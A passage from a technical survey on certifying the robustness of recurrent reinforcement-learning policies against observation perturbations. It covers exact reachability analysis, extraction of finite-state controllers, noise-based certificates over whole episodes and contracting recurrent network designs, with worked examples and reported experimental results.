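To show that an agent may never reach its goal, a verifier can look for a run that returns to an earlier pair of environment state and memory without having reached the goal. The run can then repeat forever. Both parts of the pair must match, since the agent may act differently with a different memory. The algorithm printed in the paper checks only whether the sets of pairs reachable at two different times overlap. This weaker test can raise a false alarm when the start is uncertain. For example, if a car starts somewhere in the first 5 metres of a road and advances 1 metre per step, the sets overlap, but the car never returns to an earlier position.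 Hosseini and colleagues used the algorithm on a pendulum with an uncertain start, so any failure it found there needs a check that a single run visits the same pair twice.

### Exact reachable sets with hybrid zonotopes

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the reachable states exactly for a fixed number of steps without building an unrolled network. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which add binary terms (−1 or 1) to the continuous error terms of an ordinary zonotope. Each binary term can represent the two sides of a ReLU.

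Unlike the pairs above, each of their "state pairs" joins a starting state of the environment to the state it leads to at step t. A similar construction keeps track of which hidden states belong together. Restricting the first part of the set of pairs to the allowed starting states gives every state that the agent can reach. The same set also gives every starting state that leads to an unsafe region when the second part is restricted to that region.

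In the main test, the environment was a pair of carts connected by springs. A recurrent network with 4 units imitated the carts' motion, and another with 8 units imitated an existing controller. Zhang and Xu computed the reachable sets up to step 5, which covers 0.4 seconds of motion, but did not report run times. The guarantee applies to the two networks, and extends to the carts' original equations only if the verifier also bounds the imitation error.

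The exact description still grows with the number of steps because it needs one two-valued term for each ReLU whose input can cross zero. The number of these terms rose from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5. To limit the growth, the method can describe exactly only the ReLUs with the largest potential relaxation error and use a looser triangular enclosure for the others.

Only the starting state is uncertain in this model. The observations and the environment's transitions are exact, so the result does not cover false readings during the run.

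### Extracting a finite-state controller

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the continuous hidden state altogether. They use a trained network to build a finite-state controller, and verify the controller:

1. Train an LSTM policy on example sequences of observations and actions.
2. Insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into a few numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. Three such numbers give at most 27 memory nodes.
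3. Run the modified policy in simulation and record which node follows each combination of node, action and observation.
4. Combine the controller with a known model of the environment, and calculate the exact probability that it meets the specification.
5. If the probability is too low, find the pairs of state and node responsible. If the controller's choices there are nearly random, train the LSTM on more examples from those situations. Otherwise, allow more nodes.

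The exact calculation is possible because there are finitely many pairs of environment state s and memory node n. For expected total reward, each pair has one linear equation:

V(s, n) = Σ_a p(a | n, z) · [ R(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, n′) ]

where z is the observation in s, p gives the controller's action probabilities and n′ is the next node. A similar set of equations gives the probability of reaching a goal safely.

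In one of the tests, an agent that could see only nearby cells had to cross a square grid without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. The times cover ten rounds of training, extraction and verification.

| Grid width | States in the model | Probability of success | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,725 | 0.95 | 312 |
| 10 | 49,060 | 0.85 | 2,561 |
| 20 | 798,040 | 0.98 | 8,173 |
| 30 | 4,045,840 | 0.97 | 61,350 |

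A grid of width 40 exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds. An existing solver that works directly on the POMDP ran out of memory at width 5. On that grid, verification took 2.2 of the 312 seconds, and training took about two thirds.

These probabilities have no fixed time horizon, unlike the ten-step results for Lunar Lander. But the method needs a finite model with known probabilities. The model can include noisy observations but has no adversary.

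### What the proof covers

The proof applies to the controller. Carr and colleagues state that the guarantee does not carry over directly to the network, because the controller only approximates the network.

The difference matters most for small errors that accumulate. For example, the running-sum agent turns once its memory reaches 1. If the extracted controller rounds the sum to the nearest whole number after every step, then with clean observations of 0 and errors of at most 0.1, its memory returns to 0 each time. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that the controller never turns, but the original network turns at step 10 if every error is +0.1.

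To transfer the proof from the extracted controller to the network, a verifier would have to treat each controller node as a region of the network's hidden states. For every hidden state in a region and every allowed observation, the verifier would have to show that the network takes the controller's action and that its next hidden state lies in the region for the controller's next node. This is again an invariant check on the network, which extraction was meant to avoid.

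The simpler solution is to deploy the controller instead of the network, so that the proof covers the policy in use. Rounding then removes small errors, but also small amounts of real evidence. If the true observations were 0.1 at every step, the rounded memory would never record them.

### Worst-case probabilities

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) extends extraction to environments whose probabilities are known only within intervals. The method trains a recurrent network for one possible environment, extracts a controller from it and calculates the controller's worst-case cost over all the intervals. It then picks an environment in which this controller does badly, trains the network further on that environment and repeats the process.

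Extraction also relies less on simulation. The method groups similar hidden states into nodes, then runs the network once from each node for every possible observation, so the resulting table includes observations that didn't occur in the training runs.

The networks had 16 units and the main tests used controllers with at most 9 nodes. The four environments had between 4,261 and 13,552 states, and average run times with the slowest configuration ranged from 2,502 to 10,563 seconds. In an aircraft collision task, the median worst-case cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the best controller from an earlier method. No policy could have a worst-case cost below 94.2, even with access to the full state.

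The worst-case calculation lets the environment's probabilities vary with the controller's current memory node. Galesloot and colleagues point out that this overstates the cost if the environment has no access to the controller's memory. The assumption is right, though, for an adversary that tracks the memory.

In these tests, the intervals applied only to the probabilities of the environment's moves. The same mathematics can handle uncertain observation probabilities, but the paper requires every interval to start above zero. An adversary who can freely choose between two readings needs the full interval from 0 to 1, so this model can only approximate such an adversary.

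*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* removes the gap between network and controller by optimising the controller directly. It finds the exact worst case over its list of models without evaluating each one separately, by merging the transitions that several models share. The longest list in its tests had about 131,000 models.

Each model on such a list could represent an adversary with a fixed rule for which reading to show in each state. But the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of states. With two possible readings in each of 17 states, there are 2^17 = 131,072 rules, about as many as there were models on the longest list tested. The list would still leave out any adversary that chooses readings based on the agent's memory.

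## Certifying whole episodes by adding noise and sampling

The verifiers in the last two sections analyze the network's internals, and their computation or slack grows quickly with the number of steps. Policy smoothing treats the network as a black box. The agent adds random noise to each new observation before using it, and a tester runs thousands of episodes without an attack and records the rewards. Kumar and colleagues proved a formula that converts these rewards into an episode certificate, a lower bound on the expected reward under any attack within a total budget B. The formula holds for a policy with any kind of memory.

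### Smoothing a single decision

The method was first used for classifiers. Suppose an agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its observation, makes one decision, and succeeds with probability p. If an adversary shifts the observation by B, the distribution of noisy observations also shifts by B. When B is small compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily, so the agent mostly receives observations that it could also have received without an attack.

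How far the success rate can fall depends on which noisy observations lead to success. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies the worst case: the agent succeeds only on the observations that the attack makes relatively least likely. With normal noise, these all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The boundary is then Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the clean cloud, and the attack brings the centre closer by B/σ. Therefore

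probability of success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If B = σ, the bound is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74.

### An adversary that reacts to the noise

This proof assumes that the attack moves the whole cloud of noisy observations in one direction. In an episode, the adversary can choose each perturbation after seeing the effects of earlier noise, because the agent's actions reveal something about the noisy observations it received. For example, an adversary might raise the second observation if the first noise value was positive and lower it otherwise. The two halves of the cloud of possible observation pairs then move in opposite directions, so the proof no longer applies.

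Kumar and colleagues repair it with what they call an adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma. The argument works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. An adversary that makes random choices is no stronger than one that doesn't, because some outcome of those choices does at least as much harm as the average.
2. The adversary might as well spend its whole budget, so any remainder goes into the last perturbation.
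3. The noise at the last step is new and equally spread in every direction. In the worst case, only the size of the last perturbation matters, and that size is whatever remains of the budget. The proof can therefore give it a fixed direction, so that it no longer depends on the noise of the step before.
4. The last two perturbations, of sizes a and b, now act as one fixed shift. The proof replaces them with a single perturbation of size √(a² + b²) at the earlier of the two steps.
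5. Repeating this leaves one perturbation of size B at the first step, before the adversary has seen any noise. The ordinary proof applies to it.

The bound is therefore the same as for a single decision, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), except that p is the probability that a whole noisy episode succeeds.

### Why the proof covers recurrent policies

The proof treats the agent and the environment as one system. This system need not be Markovian, so each step may depend on everything that has happened so far, including all earlier noise and perturbations. It can include an LSTM's hidden state, a transformer's stored observations or a belief state. The proof requires only that every observation the adversary can alter receives new, independent noise before the agent uses it.

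One example is the running-sum agent, which turns once its sum reaches 1. Its clean observations are again all 0, and success means that the sum is below 1 at step 100. With σ = 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1, so p = Φ(1) = 0.84. For B = 0.1, the formula gives Φ(1 − 1) = 0.5.

An adversary can reach exactly this value by adding 0.01 to each of the 100 observations, which moves the average sum to 1. If it used the whole budget on the first observation, as in the last step of the proof, it would move the sum by only 0.1, and the success rate would be 0.82. The proof uses a single early perturbation to calculate the bound, but that perturbation is not necessarily the best attack on a given agent.

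### From sampled rewards to a certificate

The tester must estimate p from a finite number of episodes, which limits the bound even for a perfect agent. If 10,000 noisy episodes all succeed, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9997) is about 3.4, the certified success rate drops below one half once B exceeds 3.4σ.

For rewards other than win or lose, the tester applies the formula to the probability of reaching each reward level and adds up the results. Suppose an agent under noise earns 200 in 80% of episodes, 100 in 15% and nothing in 5%, for an average of 175. It reaches 100 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.80. With B = σ, these fall to at least 0.74 and 0.44, so the expected reward under attack is at least 100 × 0.74 + 100 × 0.44 = 118. (A real test would first lower both probabilities to allow for sampling error.)

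The computation grows in proportion to episode length. Kumar and colleagues needed about 1.35 seconds for each episode of the Atari game Freeway, so 10,000 episodes took under four hours. The deployed agent still runs its network once per step, but it must keep adding the noise because the certificate applies only to the noisy agent.

### The effect of episode length

Policy smoothing uses a total budget, B, for the whole episode. If an adversary may perturb every observation by ε, its total over H steps can reach B = √(ε² + ε² + …) = ε√H, so an episode four times as long doubles B/σ. The table assumes that ε is a tenth of σ and that the agent succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes at every length.

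| Steps | B/σ | Certified success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.01 |

More noise would help only if the agent could still do its task. Because of the sampling limit above, certifying a success rate of one half over 1,000 steps requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 9 times ε, even if the agent never fails.

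The image-based tests used small budgets by this measure. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reported its clearest gains in Freeway for total budgets between 0.15 and 0.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by 1/255, the limit per frame in the Atari tests by Zhang and colleagues, uses 84/255 ≈ 0.33 of this budget. A total of 0.4 therefore allows one such frame in the whole game.

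### Experiments on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues trained agents with noise and ran 10,000 noisy episodes for each certificate, at 95% confidence.

| Task | Frames the agent uses | Length of an episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 1 or 5 | up to 200 steps | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| Pong, one round | 4 | roughly 100 steps | 1 for winning the round |
| Freeway | 4 | 250 steps | game score |
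| Mountain Car | 5 | up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal |

The Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. Without this, an agent could have memorised a winning sequence of actions and ignored its observations. Mountain Car tested the method on continuous actions.

The adversary was the sensor attacker from the discussion of frame stacking, so each altered frame and its noise stayed unchanged in the agent's memory until the frame left the window. A false observation would enter a recurrent network the same way.

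In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the reward certified for the noisy agents against any adversary was higher than the reward ordinary agents earned under one practical attack. That attack used its budget only on steps where a wrong action would lower the estimated reward by more than a set amount. A version adapted to the noisy agents reduced their reward much less than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. The noisy agents are hard to attack partly because each action depends on a noise value the attacker can't predict.

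The researchers also compared a Cartpole agent that sees only the current frame with one that sees the five most recent frames. One frame is enough for this task because it includes the speeds of the cart and pole. Both agents received useful certificates, but without noise the five-frame agent was much more vulnerable to attack. The researchers suggest this is because its 20 inputs, compared with 4, led to a more complex network. The two agents also had different learning rates, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

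The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side scores 21 goals. The certified reward was below what an ordinary agent earned under attack. The formula has to hold even in environments where one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, whereas losing a round of Pong has little effect on the next. A full game has 21 to 41 rounds, so the adversary needs 4.6 to 6.4 times the total budget to attack every round as strongly as a single one, but the agent can't tolerate a matching increase in noise.

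### When a fixed window removes the effect of length

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, avoid the effect of length for models that make predictions from the last w inputs of a stream. If ε is the average size of the perturbations, noise limits the loss in average accuracy to

w · erf(ε / (2√2·σ))

where erf is the error function. The length of the stream doesn't appear. With ε = 0.1σ, the loss is at most 0.08 for a window of 2 and 0.20 for a window of 5, but a window of 26 makes the bound useless because it exceeds 1. The researchers tested the method on recognising spoken digits and human activities.

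The proof assumes that a perturbation affects only the w predictions that use it. This is true when a model labels a recording, but not in a closed loop, where a wrong action can change later observations. The result therefore doesn't certify agents, even those with short windows.

### Other sampling certificates

The CROP method of Wu and colleagues includes two bounds that also rely on adding noise to whole episodes. Both convert a per-step limit of ε to a total of ε√H. The first bounds the average reward under attack. With B = σ, it subtracts 80% of the range of possible rewards, so an agent that wins 95% of noisy games has a certified win rate of 15%, compared with 74% from the formula above.

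The second bound applies to a percentile of the reward. For example, with B = σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the rewards without an attack. In tests on Freeway and Pong, this bound was much tighter than the first. The useful amount of noise depended heavily on the game. Freeway agents could tolerate a standard deviation of up to 1.0, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most Pong agents.

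Wu and colleagues define a policy as a function of the current state and prove these bounds for perturbation sequences that are fixed in advance. But both bounds also hold for history-dependent policies and for adversaries that react to the noise, because the percentile bound is another form of Kumar and colleagues' formula, and that formula implies the weaker average bound. CROP's third reward certificate, the tree search described earlier, does need a memoryless policy and a deterministic environment.

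*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReCePS, a method that measures how far an attack can shift the probabilities of different episodes, then uses convex optimisation to find the lowest expected reward within that distance. It also handles attacks limited by the total absolute size of their changes, and attacks that replace some of the agent's actions. In Cartpole and Freeway, it gave higher certified rewards than policy smoothing, though the advantage shrank as the noise increased.

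This kind of improvement has a limit. Kumar and colleagues' bound is exact at every reward level in a one-step game where the reward falls steadily as one noisy input rises. So even with unlimited episodes, no valid method that uses only the rewards of noisy episodes can beat it. Any gain must come from making better use of a limited number of episodes.

Li and colleagues extended ReCePS in September 2026 to a risk-averse measure of reward. They found that training an agent to avoid risk generally raised its certified bound, especially for large budgets, but too much caution lowered it again.

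ReCePS and this extension place the whole perturbation at the first step. Li and colleagues call this an assumption, and taken literally it would exclude most attacks. For normal noise and a budget on the root of the summed squares, the adaptive lemma proves that the bounds also cover attacks spread over several steps. The same holds for a budget on the sum of absolute sizes, since that sum is never smaller than the root of the summed squares. Both papers define policies as memoryless, but with the lemma, their bounds on observation attacks also hold for policies with memory.

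| Certificate | Bounds | Needs a memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, policy smoothing | Success rate or expected reward | No |
| Wu and colleagues, noise over whole episodes | Expected reward or percentile | Stated, but unnecessary |
| Wu and colleagues, tree search | Lowest possible reward | Yes |
| Mu and colleagues | Expected reward | Stated, but unnecessary |
| Li and colleagues | Risk-averse reward | Stated, but unnecessary |

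### Noise in the hidden state

How strongly a network remembers affects the formula only through p, because the smoothing noise enters the hidden state along with the observations. At step 100, the noise in the running sum has a standard deviation of 1, which equals the distance to its threshold. An agent that puts a weight of 0.8 on its old memory has a standard deviation of only 0.17 and almost never turns by mistake. With B = σ, the certified success rate after 10,000 episodes is about 0.99 for this agent and at most 0.5 for the running sum. Less noise would disturb a long memory less, but it would also raise B/σ.

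Memory can also reduce the effect of noise. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a constant quantity is positive, when its true value is 1 and each reading has noise with σ = 1. A decision based on one reading is correct with probability 0.84, and the certified rate for B = 1 is 0.5. If the agent averages nine readings, it is correct with probability 0.9987, and the certified rate rises to 0.98. The gain disappears under a per-step limit of 1, because the total budget over nine readings is then 3 and the certified rate is again 0.5. Averaging is impossible when the agent sees an important signal only once, as in the T-maze. If noise makes the agent misread that signal, the agent still remembers it wrongly at the end of the corridor.

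Noise can lower performance so much that designers leave it out. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every training method it compared. It therefore recommends deploying the policy without noise, even though its certificates only cover the policy with noise.

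Training can recover part of the loss. Wang and colleagues train a Q-network on noisy observations and penalise small gaps between the scores of its two best actions. They also train it to imitate the choices of a second network, which learns the ordinary scores. In Cartpole with five frames and σ = 0.4, this doubled the certified reward at total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Gains in Atari games were smaller, and training took about twice as long in most tasks. The method widens the gap for the current input, so with a recurrent policy it would also have to account for noise already in the hidden state.

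A limited search found no test of policy smoothing on an LSTM or transformer policy. Kumar, Wang and their colleagues tested feedforward and convolutional networks with windows of at most five frames. Testing a recurrent policy would require no new theory. The agent would add noise to each observation once, before updating its hidden state, and the tester would run the episodes as before. A transformer would have to store the noisy observations. If it stored the originals and drew new noise each time it read them, one perturbation could affect m noisy inputs, increasing the effective budget by a factor of √m.

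## Recurrent networks built to forget perturbations

The certificates so far apply to networks that are already trained, and most of them get weaker or harder to compute as episodes get longer. Another approach builds the network so that old errors always fade from its memory. Control engineers developed most of these methods for networks that model equipment such as water tanks and brakes. The mathematics also applies to a policy's memory, with the agent's observations as the input.

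### Contraction, incremental stability and gain

Suppose two copies of a recurrent network start with different hidden states, h_0 and h_0′, and then receive the same observations. The network is contracting if

‖h_t − h_t′‖ ≤ K·ρ^t·‖h_0 − h_0′‖

for some K of at least 1 and some rate ρ below 1, whatever the observations and starting states are. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use this definition. If an adversary perturbs a single observation, the clean and perturbed runs receive the same inputs from the next step on, so the deviation fades. With K = 1 and ρ = 0.9, less than 1% of it is left after 44 steps. (This assumes that the agent's actions don't change its later observations, a complication for the next section.) A K above 1 allows the deviation to grow at first, for example while an error passes from one unit to another through a large weight.

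Contraction compares runs with the same inputs. Incremental input-to-state stability also covers inputs that keep differing:

‖h_t − h_t′‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h_0′‖, t) + γ(largest ‖o_s − o_s′‖ so far)

β fades to zero over time, and γ is zero when the inputs are equal and grows with the largest difference between them. If both runs start from the same hidden state and the adversary perturbs every observation by at most ε, the deviation never exceeds γ(ε). If the adversary perturbs only one observation, we can treat the next step as a new start. The inputs are equal from then on, so only β remains.

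Ordinary input-to-state stability is weaker. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) explains that it keeps the hidden state bounded when the inputs are bounded. Two runs with almost equal inputs can still end up far apart within those bounds. *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-line test of this property for LSTMs, but passing it is not enough for a robustness certificate.

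The incremental gain is the smallest g for which two runs from the same starting state always satisfy

√(Σ‖y_t − y_t′‖²) ≤ g·√(Σ‖o_t − o_t′‖²)

where y_t is the network's output. After one perturbation of size ε, all the resulting output changes together have a combined size of at most g·ε. Like the Lipschitz constant of Hamelbeck and Schiffer, the gain suits a total budget better than a per-step one, because perturbing each of T observations by ε raises the limit to g·ε·√T. For the one-number memory h_t = a·h_{t-1} + x_t, the gain is 1/(1 − a), which is 5 for a weight of 0.8. The running sum has no finite gain.

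### A bound that holds for ever

Suppose changing an observation by one unit moves the next hidden state by at most L. To bound the effect of perturbing every observation, we can consider a series of runs. In run 0 all observations are clean, in run 1 only the first is perturbed, in run 2 the first two are perturbed, and so on up to run t.

Runs i − 1 and i differ only in observation i. This moves their hidden states apart by at most L·ε at step i, and contraction reduces the gap to at most K·ρ^(t−i)·L·ε by step t. Adding up the gaps between neighbouring runs gives

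d_t ≤ K·L·ε·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(t−1)) < K·L·ε/(1 − ρ)

If every step shrinks the distance, K is 1 and the deviation always stays below L·ε/(1 − ρ). With L = 1, ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.5.

The same number gives a certificate for the action. Suppose that moving the hidden state by one unit changes each action's score by at most M. The adversary can't change the choice if the best action's score leads the next by more than

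2·M·K·L·ε/(1 − ρ)

This certificate covers any whole history, regardless of length, and requires no unrolling. An agent can check it even during an attack. If the lead computed from its perturbed memory is large enough, the clean observations would have led to the same action.

### Conditions for GRUs and LSTMs

An ordinary GRU or LSTM may or may not be contracting. Researchers have derived inequalities on the weights that guarantee incremental stability. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that a single-layer GRU has the property if

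‖U_r‖·(‖U_f‖/4 + s_f) < 1 − ‖U_z‖·(1 + r)/(4·(1 − s_z))

Here U_r, U_f and U_z are the weights on the old hidden state in the new candidate, the gate inside the candidate and the gate that mixes old and new, respectively. The norm ‖U‖ is the largest row sum of absolute weights. The upper bounds s_f and s_z on the two gates, and r on the candidate, are also computed from absolute weights. The 4s appear because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. The result assumes that the inputs and the initial hidden state lie between −1 and 1.

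The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it rejects many stable networks. Take a GRU with one unit and both gates fixed at 0.5:

h_t = 0.5·h_{t-1} + 0.5·tanh(−1.5·h_{t-1} + o_t)

This corresponds to U_r = −3, so the left side of the inequality is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the network fails the test. But when two copies of the network receive the same observation, each step multiplies the difference between them by a number from −0.25 to 0.5, so the network contracts at a rate of 0.5 or better. The test does not detect this because the norm is the same for 3 and −3.

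The test also assumes that every gate takes its worst value at the same time. Since s_z can't be smaller than the sigmoid of ‖U_z‖, a GRU can pass only if ‖U_z‖ is below about 1.04. The hidden state alone can therefore move a passing GRU's mixing gate only between about 0.26 and 0.74, so the network can't use its memory to switch sharply between keeping and replacing what it has stored.

A designer can check the inequality after training or enforce it during training. Standard training software doesn't support such constraints, so Bonassi and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when the inequality fails and stop training only once it holds.

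An LSTM has two kinds of memory, a stored value and a gated output, so its analysis follows two deviations. A 2 × 2 matrix N limits how the old deviations affect the new ones, and a vector n limits the effect of the new observation. If N's largest eigenvalue is below 1, old errors fade, and the limit on the two deviations approaches

(I − N)⁻¹·n·ε

where I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix form of L·ε/(1 − ρ). For LSTMs with several layers, Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, prove that it is enough for each layer to pass a similar test. They enforced the test on a two-layer LSTM that predicts the pressures in an electronically controlled brake, and it fitted the measurements better than a linear model.

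### Recovery time after a disturbance

A guarantee that errors fade is of little use unless it specifies how quickly. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) defines a recovery time for LSTMs. Two runs receive different inputs until some step and identical inputs afterwards. The recovery time is the time from when the inputs become identical until the outputs are within a chosen tolerance of each other and stay there. It is infinite if that never happens.

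Yoshihara and colleagues bound the recovery time using only the weights. They calculate the largest possible distance between two memories, and then how long that distance takes to shrink enough at the guaranteed rate. For example, with K = 1, if the outputs can differ by at most 10 and the tolerance is 0.1, recovery takes at most 90 steps at a rate of 0.95 and 7 at a rate of 0.5.

They also make the test less conservative. Limits on the hidden state give limits on the gates, which give narrower limits on the hidden state, and so on. For 20 small LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds of this reduced the largest eigenvalue of the matrix by 32% on average, and all the networks then passed.

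In a more realistic test, an LSTM with 22 units predicted the water levels in two connected tanks. Yoshihara and colleagues compared ordinary training, training with random pulses added to the readings, and training with a penalty on eigenvalues above 0.95. During testing, they raised both level readings by 1, 5 or 9 units for 11 steps. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest disturbances.

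| Training | Average error without disturbance | Recovery time, size 1 | Recovery time, size 9 | Peak error, size 1 | Peak error, size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.007 | 21.31 | 24.39 | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| Pulses of up to 10 | 0.012 | 4.49 | 4.90 | 0.26 | 5.88 |
| Stability penalty | 0.010 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 2.80 |

The network trained with the penalty recovered more than 20 times faster than the ordinary network, but its peak error was seven times as large for the small disturbance and more than twice as large for the large disturbance.

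Fast recovery and a small peak can conflict, as in a memory that averages its inputs, h_t = a·h_{t-1} + (1 − a)·x_t. With a = 0.9, a single error of 1 moves the memory by 0.1, and the effect takes 22 more steps to fall below 0.01. With a = 0.5, the same error moves the memory by 0.5 but takes only 6 more steps to fall below 0.01. A network that forgets quickly has to rely more on its latest reading. Fast recovery is of little use against an adversary who perturbs every observation, because the network never gets a clean period in which to recover. Yoshihara and colleagues suggest calculating γ explicitly as a next step, which would give a limit on the peak.

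Their guarantees are also loose. The bound on the penalised network's recovery time was 19.32, around 20 times the measured values. The ordinary network failed the test, with an eigenvalue of about 10¹¹ against a limit of 1, but still recovered from all three disturbances.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues designed a type of network that can't fail such a test. Their recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, combines a linear memory with a layer of neurons w_t:

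h_t = A·h_{t-1} + B·w_t + (terms for o_t and a bias)

w_t = σ(C·h_{t-1} + D·w_t + (terms for o_t and a bias))

Here σ is a function such as tanh or ReLU, whose slope is always between 0 and 1. Since w_t appears on both sides of its equation, computing it requires solving for an equilibrium of the neurons. If each neuron depends only on earlier ones, their values can be computed in order instead. This restricted version performed about as well as the general one in the tests.

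To prove contraction, take two copies with the same observation, and let Δh be the difference between their old hidden states, Δw the difference between their neurons' outputs and Δv = C·Δh + D·Δw the difference between their neurons' inputs. The proof needs a positive definite matrix P, which defines a weighted squared distance ΔhᵀPΔh, and a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries. The condition is that

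ΔhᵀPΔh − (AΔh + BΔw)ᵀP(AΔh + BΔw) > 2·ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw)

for all Δh and Δw that are not both zero. The left side is the old squared distance minus the new one. The right side is never negative for real neurons, because of the same slope limits that Hamelbeck and Schiffer use. The distance therefore shrinks at every step. Everything in the condition is quadratic, so it amounts to requiring that one matrix, built from the weights, P and Λ, is positive definite.

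The one-unit GRU that failed the earlier test is also a REN, with A = B = 0.5, C = −1.5 and D = 0. With P = 1 and Λ = 0.5, the condition becomes

0.75·Δh² + Δh·Δw + 0.75·Δw² > 0

which is always true. The matrix condition keeps the signs of the weights, so it can recognise that the negative feedback is harmless.

Checking this condition repeatedly during training would be slow for a large network. The REN's direct parameterization avoids the check:

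1. Take any matrix X and compute H = XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity matrix. H is positive definite for every X.
2. Set H equal to the matrix in a rearranged version of the condition.
3. Solve for P, Λ, A, B, C and D, which takes only simple matrix operations.
4. Choose the remaining weights freely.

Training adjusts X by ordinary gradient descent, and every value of X gives a contracting network. Similarly, to keep a single weight between −1 and 1, a designer can train an unrestricted number x and use tanh(x) as the weight. Every contracting REN has a finite incremental gain, but it may be large. An extended version of H also keeps this gain below a limit chosen in advance.

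Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration measurements taken from an F-16 fighter jet while a device shook its wing. They also ran a gradient search for the inputs with the largest gain.

| Chosen limit on the gain | Largest gain found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

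Lowering the gain reduces accuracy. At a limit of 10, the search found a gain of 8.8, so the guarantee is at most 14% above the true gain. An LSTM and a plain recurrent network with about as many parameters as the REN were far more sensitive. In one comparison, small adversarial perturbations revealed gains of 290 and 980, respectively. The REN without a chosen limit was slightly more accurate than the LSTM.

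In *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, Shakib (2025) uses the matrix P after training to reduce the number of memory units while preserving the guaranteed contraction rate and gain limit. The method works for any smaller size, but the smaller network may be less accurate.

### Sharper conditions for networks without gates

*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, April 2026) gives sharper matrix conditions for two kinds of plain recurrent network, firing-rate and Hopfield networks. Many earlier conditions assumed only that the slope of a neuron's activation function is between −1 and 1. But ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never slope downwards, so conditions for them can assume a slope between 0 and 1, and more networks then meet those conditions.

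The difference is easy to see in a single neuron that changes continuously:

dh/dt = −h + tanh(w·h + o)

The older assumption guarantees contraction only for w between −1 and 1. The new condition holds for every w below 1, including −100. A large negative weight pushes the copy with the higher memory value down harder, so the two copies approach each other.

Most agents update their memory in discrete steps, which reduces the benefit. In h_t = tanh(−100·h_{t-1} + o_t), the correction overshoots, and a small difference can grow a hundredfold in one step. A single discrete-time neuron still needs a weight between −1 and 1. Gokhale and colleagues prove that any weight matrix satisfying one of their discrete-time conditions also satisfies the matching continuous-time condition. Their conditions don't cover LSTMs or GRUs.

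They also give a formula for all the weight matrices that pass the continuous-time condition for firing-rate networks:

W = 2·√(1 − c)·E·S·R − E²·R²

Here c is the contraction rate in continuous time, E is any positive diagonal matrix, R is any positive definite matrix and S is any matrix that never lengthens a vector. As with RENs, training can adjust these parts freely. A network built this way classified 78.3% of small colour photographs correctly with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier design with 172,000. This suggests the additional weight matrices are useful, but each photograph is a single input, so the test doesn't involve remembering a sequence.

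### The conflict with long memory

The main objection to contraction is that some tasks require an agent to remember. In the T-maze, two episodes may differ only in the signal at the start of the corridor. After that, the agent receives the same observations in both, so a contracting network's two memories approach each other. With K = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a corridor of 100 steps leaves less than 0.003% of the initial difference. This is true of every network with that guarantee, regardless of its size or training. Exact counting has the same problem. If an agent has to count the doors it has passed, the first door's effect on its memory fades as it passes later ones.

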